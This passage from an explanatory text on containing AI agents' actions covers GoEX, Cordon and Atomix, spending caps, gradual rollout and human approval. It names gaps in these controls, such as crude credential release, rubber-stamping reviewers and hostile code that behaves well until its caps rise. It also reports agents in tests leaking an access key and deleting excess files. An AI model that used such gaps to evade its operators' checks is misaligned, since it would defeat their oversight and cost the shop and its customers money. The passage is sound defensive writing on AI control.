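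For databases, GoEX offers two methods. It can keep a transaction open until the user decides whether to commit it, which gives a reliable undo but may make other users wait. Or it can make the change immediately and have the model write a command that reverses it. GoEX first tests that command on a small imitation of the database, but the model writes the imitation too and may leave out the case in which the command fails.

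GoEX can undo the deletion of an e-mail if it saves a copy first. For sending an e-mail, it relies on confinement, but its method is crude. It releases a service's credentials if the user's request contains the service's name, so "don't post this on Slack" would release the Slack credentials. Patil and colleagues report no measurements, so their paper is mainly useful as a statement of the problem.

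### Cordon and Atomix

Two systems from 2026 hold effects back until a whole task is ready. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's file changes in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

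In the Cordon example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an access key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message. Each step is reasonable on its own. The message is still in the outbox, and Cordon's record connects it to the key even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45, and Cordon intercepted every one in time. Rules modeled on existing defenses stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. The gap probably overstates Cordon's advantage, because the team built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for and wrote its own versions of the other defenses. Every task was risky, so the test couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. On selected ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without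 it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% both ways on the other).

Cordon undid an agent's file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent's work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary reset left a median of 73 differences, and the work couldn't resume in any trial. Adding Git's clean-up command let the work resume in 12 trials. The other three failed because Git doesn't restore all file permissions.

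*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles effects according to their kind. For example, if an agent books a hotel, a car and a flight and then e-mails a confirmation, Atomix lets the bookings go ahead because it can cancel them, but holds the e-mail and notifies the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the e-mail.

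Atomix also makes agents wait for earlier work on the same records. It gives each task T a number e(T) and keeps a marker, frontier(r), for each resource r. The marker reaches a number only when every task with a lower number that uses r has finished. A task can become final only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that it read or changed.

If task 12 has read a hotel booking that task 9 is still editing, task 12 has to wait. If task 9 then changes the booking, Atomix aborts task 12, because its plan relies on old data.

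Mohammadi and colleagues tested the e-mail gate by running each design through 500 cases in which the task failed and no message should have gone out.

| Design | Messages sent by mistake |
|---|---:|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with e-mail in the wrong class | 300 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, while Atomix needed 17. The 300 mistakes show how much the gate depends on the person who classifies the tools, since one wrong label disables it.

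In a separate test of customer service tasks, 30% of tool calls failed at random. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, restoring a saved state completed 16, and most other methods completed two or fewer. Atomix and saved states therefore performed about equally well at recovery. Atomix's clear advantage over saved states is in preventing mistaken messages.

Atomix can't fully protect a task with two irreversible effects, because it has to release them one after the other and can't undo the first if the second fails. To prevent this, each outside service would have to guarantee its effect before either one acted, and ordinary mail servers and web services can't do that. Atomix reports to the operator what went out and what failed. It doesn't check whether a customer deserves a refund, so something else, such as the mediator, has to do so.

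### Caps and the worst loss

A cap works even when nobody has recognized the program as faulty. Let a be the most it can refund per order, n the most orders it can refund in any 24 hours, and t the number of days until the operator stops it. The worst loss is

a × n × ⌈t⌉,

where ⌈t⌉ is t rounded up to a whole number. The refund program can lose €50 × 40 = €2,000 in a day, or €6,000 if the operator finds the misuse after three days.

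| Cap per order | Orders per 24 hours | Operator stops it after | Worst loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| €50 | 40 | 3 days | €6,000 |
| €25 | 40 | 3 days | €3,000 |
| €50 | 20 | 3 days | €3,000 |
| €50 | 40 | 1.5 days | €4,000 |
| €25 | 40 | 1.5 days | €2,000 |

Halving either cap halves the loss, but halving the detection time reduces it by only a third here, because a hostile program can use up each day's allowance in the first minute. Adding an hourly cap makes fast detection more valuable. With at most five orders in any hour, an operator who notices after two hours loses no more than €500. Lower caps also make honest customers wait longer. If delivery problems give 60 people valid claims on one day, a limit of 20 leaves 40 of them waiting.

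The formula assumes that the counter covers the last 24 hours. If it resets at midnight instead, misuse that lasts from 23:50 on Monday to 23:50 on Thursday can use four daily allowances, or €8,000, in three days.

Holding refunds reduces the loss further. If every refund waits 24 hours before the shop pays it, an operator who discovers the misuse after three days can still cancel the last day's refunds, so the loss falls from €6,000 to €4,000.

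Caps on separate programs add up. Ten refund programs, each capped at €2,000 a day, could together lose €20,000 a day, so the owner also needs a total cap on the account that pays the refunds. Caps on the number of actions do little against leaks, because a single message can contain the whole customer list.

An operator can cap the number of other computers a program changes. If a program updates the software on 200 cash registers, a limit of ten an hour leaves 190 unharmed when the first ten fail. The cap has to count every machine an action affects, including those the program never contacts. Otherwise, changing a settings file that all 200 registers read would count as changing one machine.

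Staging makes such caps stricter. In one of Cordon's test cases, an agent runs a clean-up command inside a folder it is allowed to edit, and the command deletes far more files than expected. An ordinary cap of 100 files would stop the command only after it had deleted 100. Cordon counts the staged deletions before applying any of them and discards them all if there are too many.

### Gradual rollout

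When a model produces a new version of the refund program, the operator can start it with tighter caps and relax them as it proves reliable. Caps of five orders a day and €20 per order limit the new version's losses to €100 a day. The old version handles the remaining orders, and the two must share one overall cap.

The rarer the fault, the longer this trial should last, because a short trial will probably miss a rare fault, as with recordings of rare actions. If a fault affects one order in 200, a trial of 20 orders has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 600 orders, or four months at five orders a day. Someone also has to recognize the fault when it appears. An operator who accepts a new version every week will never finish such a trial, so it makes sense to combine several changes into one version or keep the tight caps permanently.

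A trial also works poorly against hostile code, which can behave well until the caps rise. The browser extensions that turned into spyware had behaved normally for years.

### Asking a person first

The operator can require a person's confirmation for an irreversible effect. This helps only if the person rejects some requests. If reviewers catch a fraction c of bad requests, the worst loss falls on average to (1 − c) times its former value. A worst loss of €2,000 a day falls to €200 with c = 0.9, but only to €1,800 with c = 0.1.

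Reviewers who see mostly harmless requests have little reason to read them. If attacks were as rare as in the Tether example, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time but would let every attack through.

Neither Cordon's nor Atomix's evaluation measured how carefully people review requests. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with fixed policies in place of human judgment. When the policy approved everything, the average task took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 without Cordon, so asking for approval added 22.7% to the time in that setup. Cordon flagged every risky task, but its warnings provide no benefit if the approver always agrees.

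People may refuse more readily when they can see the actual changes, though the evidence is informal. Lamprou and colleagues report that users of `try` often discarded changes when a program had written outside the expected folder or changed more files than expected. These users were the team's own colleagues and students, and the report gives no counts. The list of changes can grow too long to read. An add-on for `try` uses a language model to summarize it, but a user who reads only the summary will miss any important deletion the model leaves out.

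To ask reviewers less often, the operator can require confirmation only in unusual cases, as the refund program's grant does. A second model can also screen requests, although in L3M this nearly doubled the number of model calls. The operator can check whether reviewers still read the requests by occasionally inserting a harmless fake one that they should refuse.

Each approval should also cover as little as possible. Cordon ties an approval to one task, one action, one destination and a limited time, so approving a €45 refund to one customer doesn't approve the next refund. If nobody answers in time, the refund should not be sent. The customer waits longer, but the shop can still pay the next morning.
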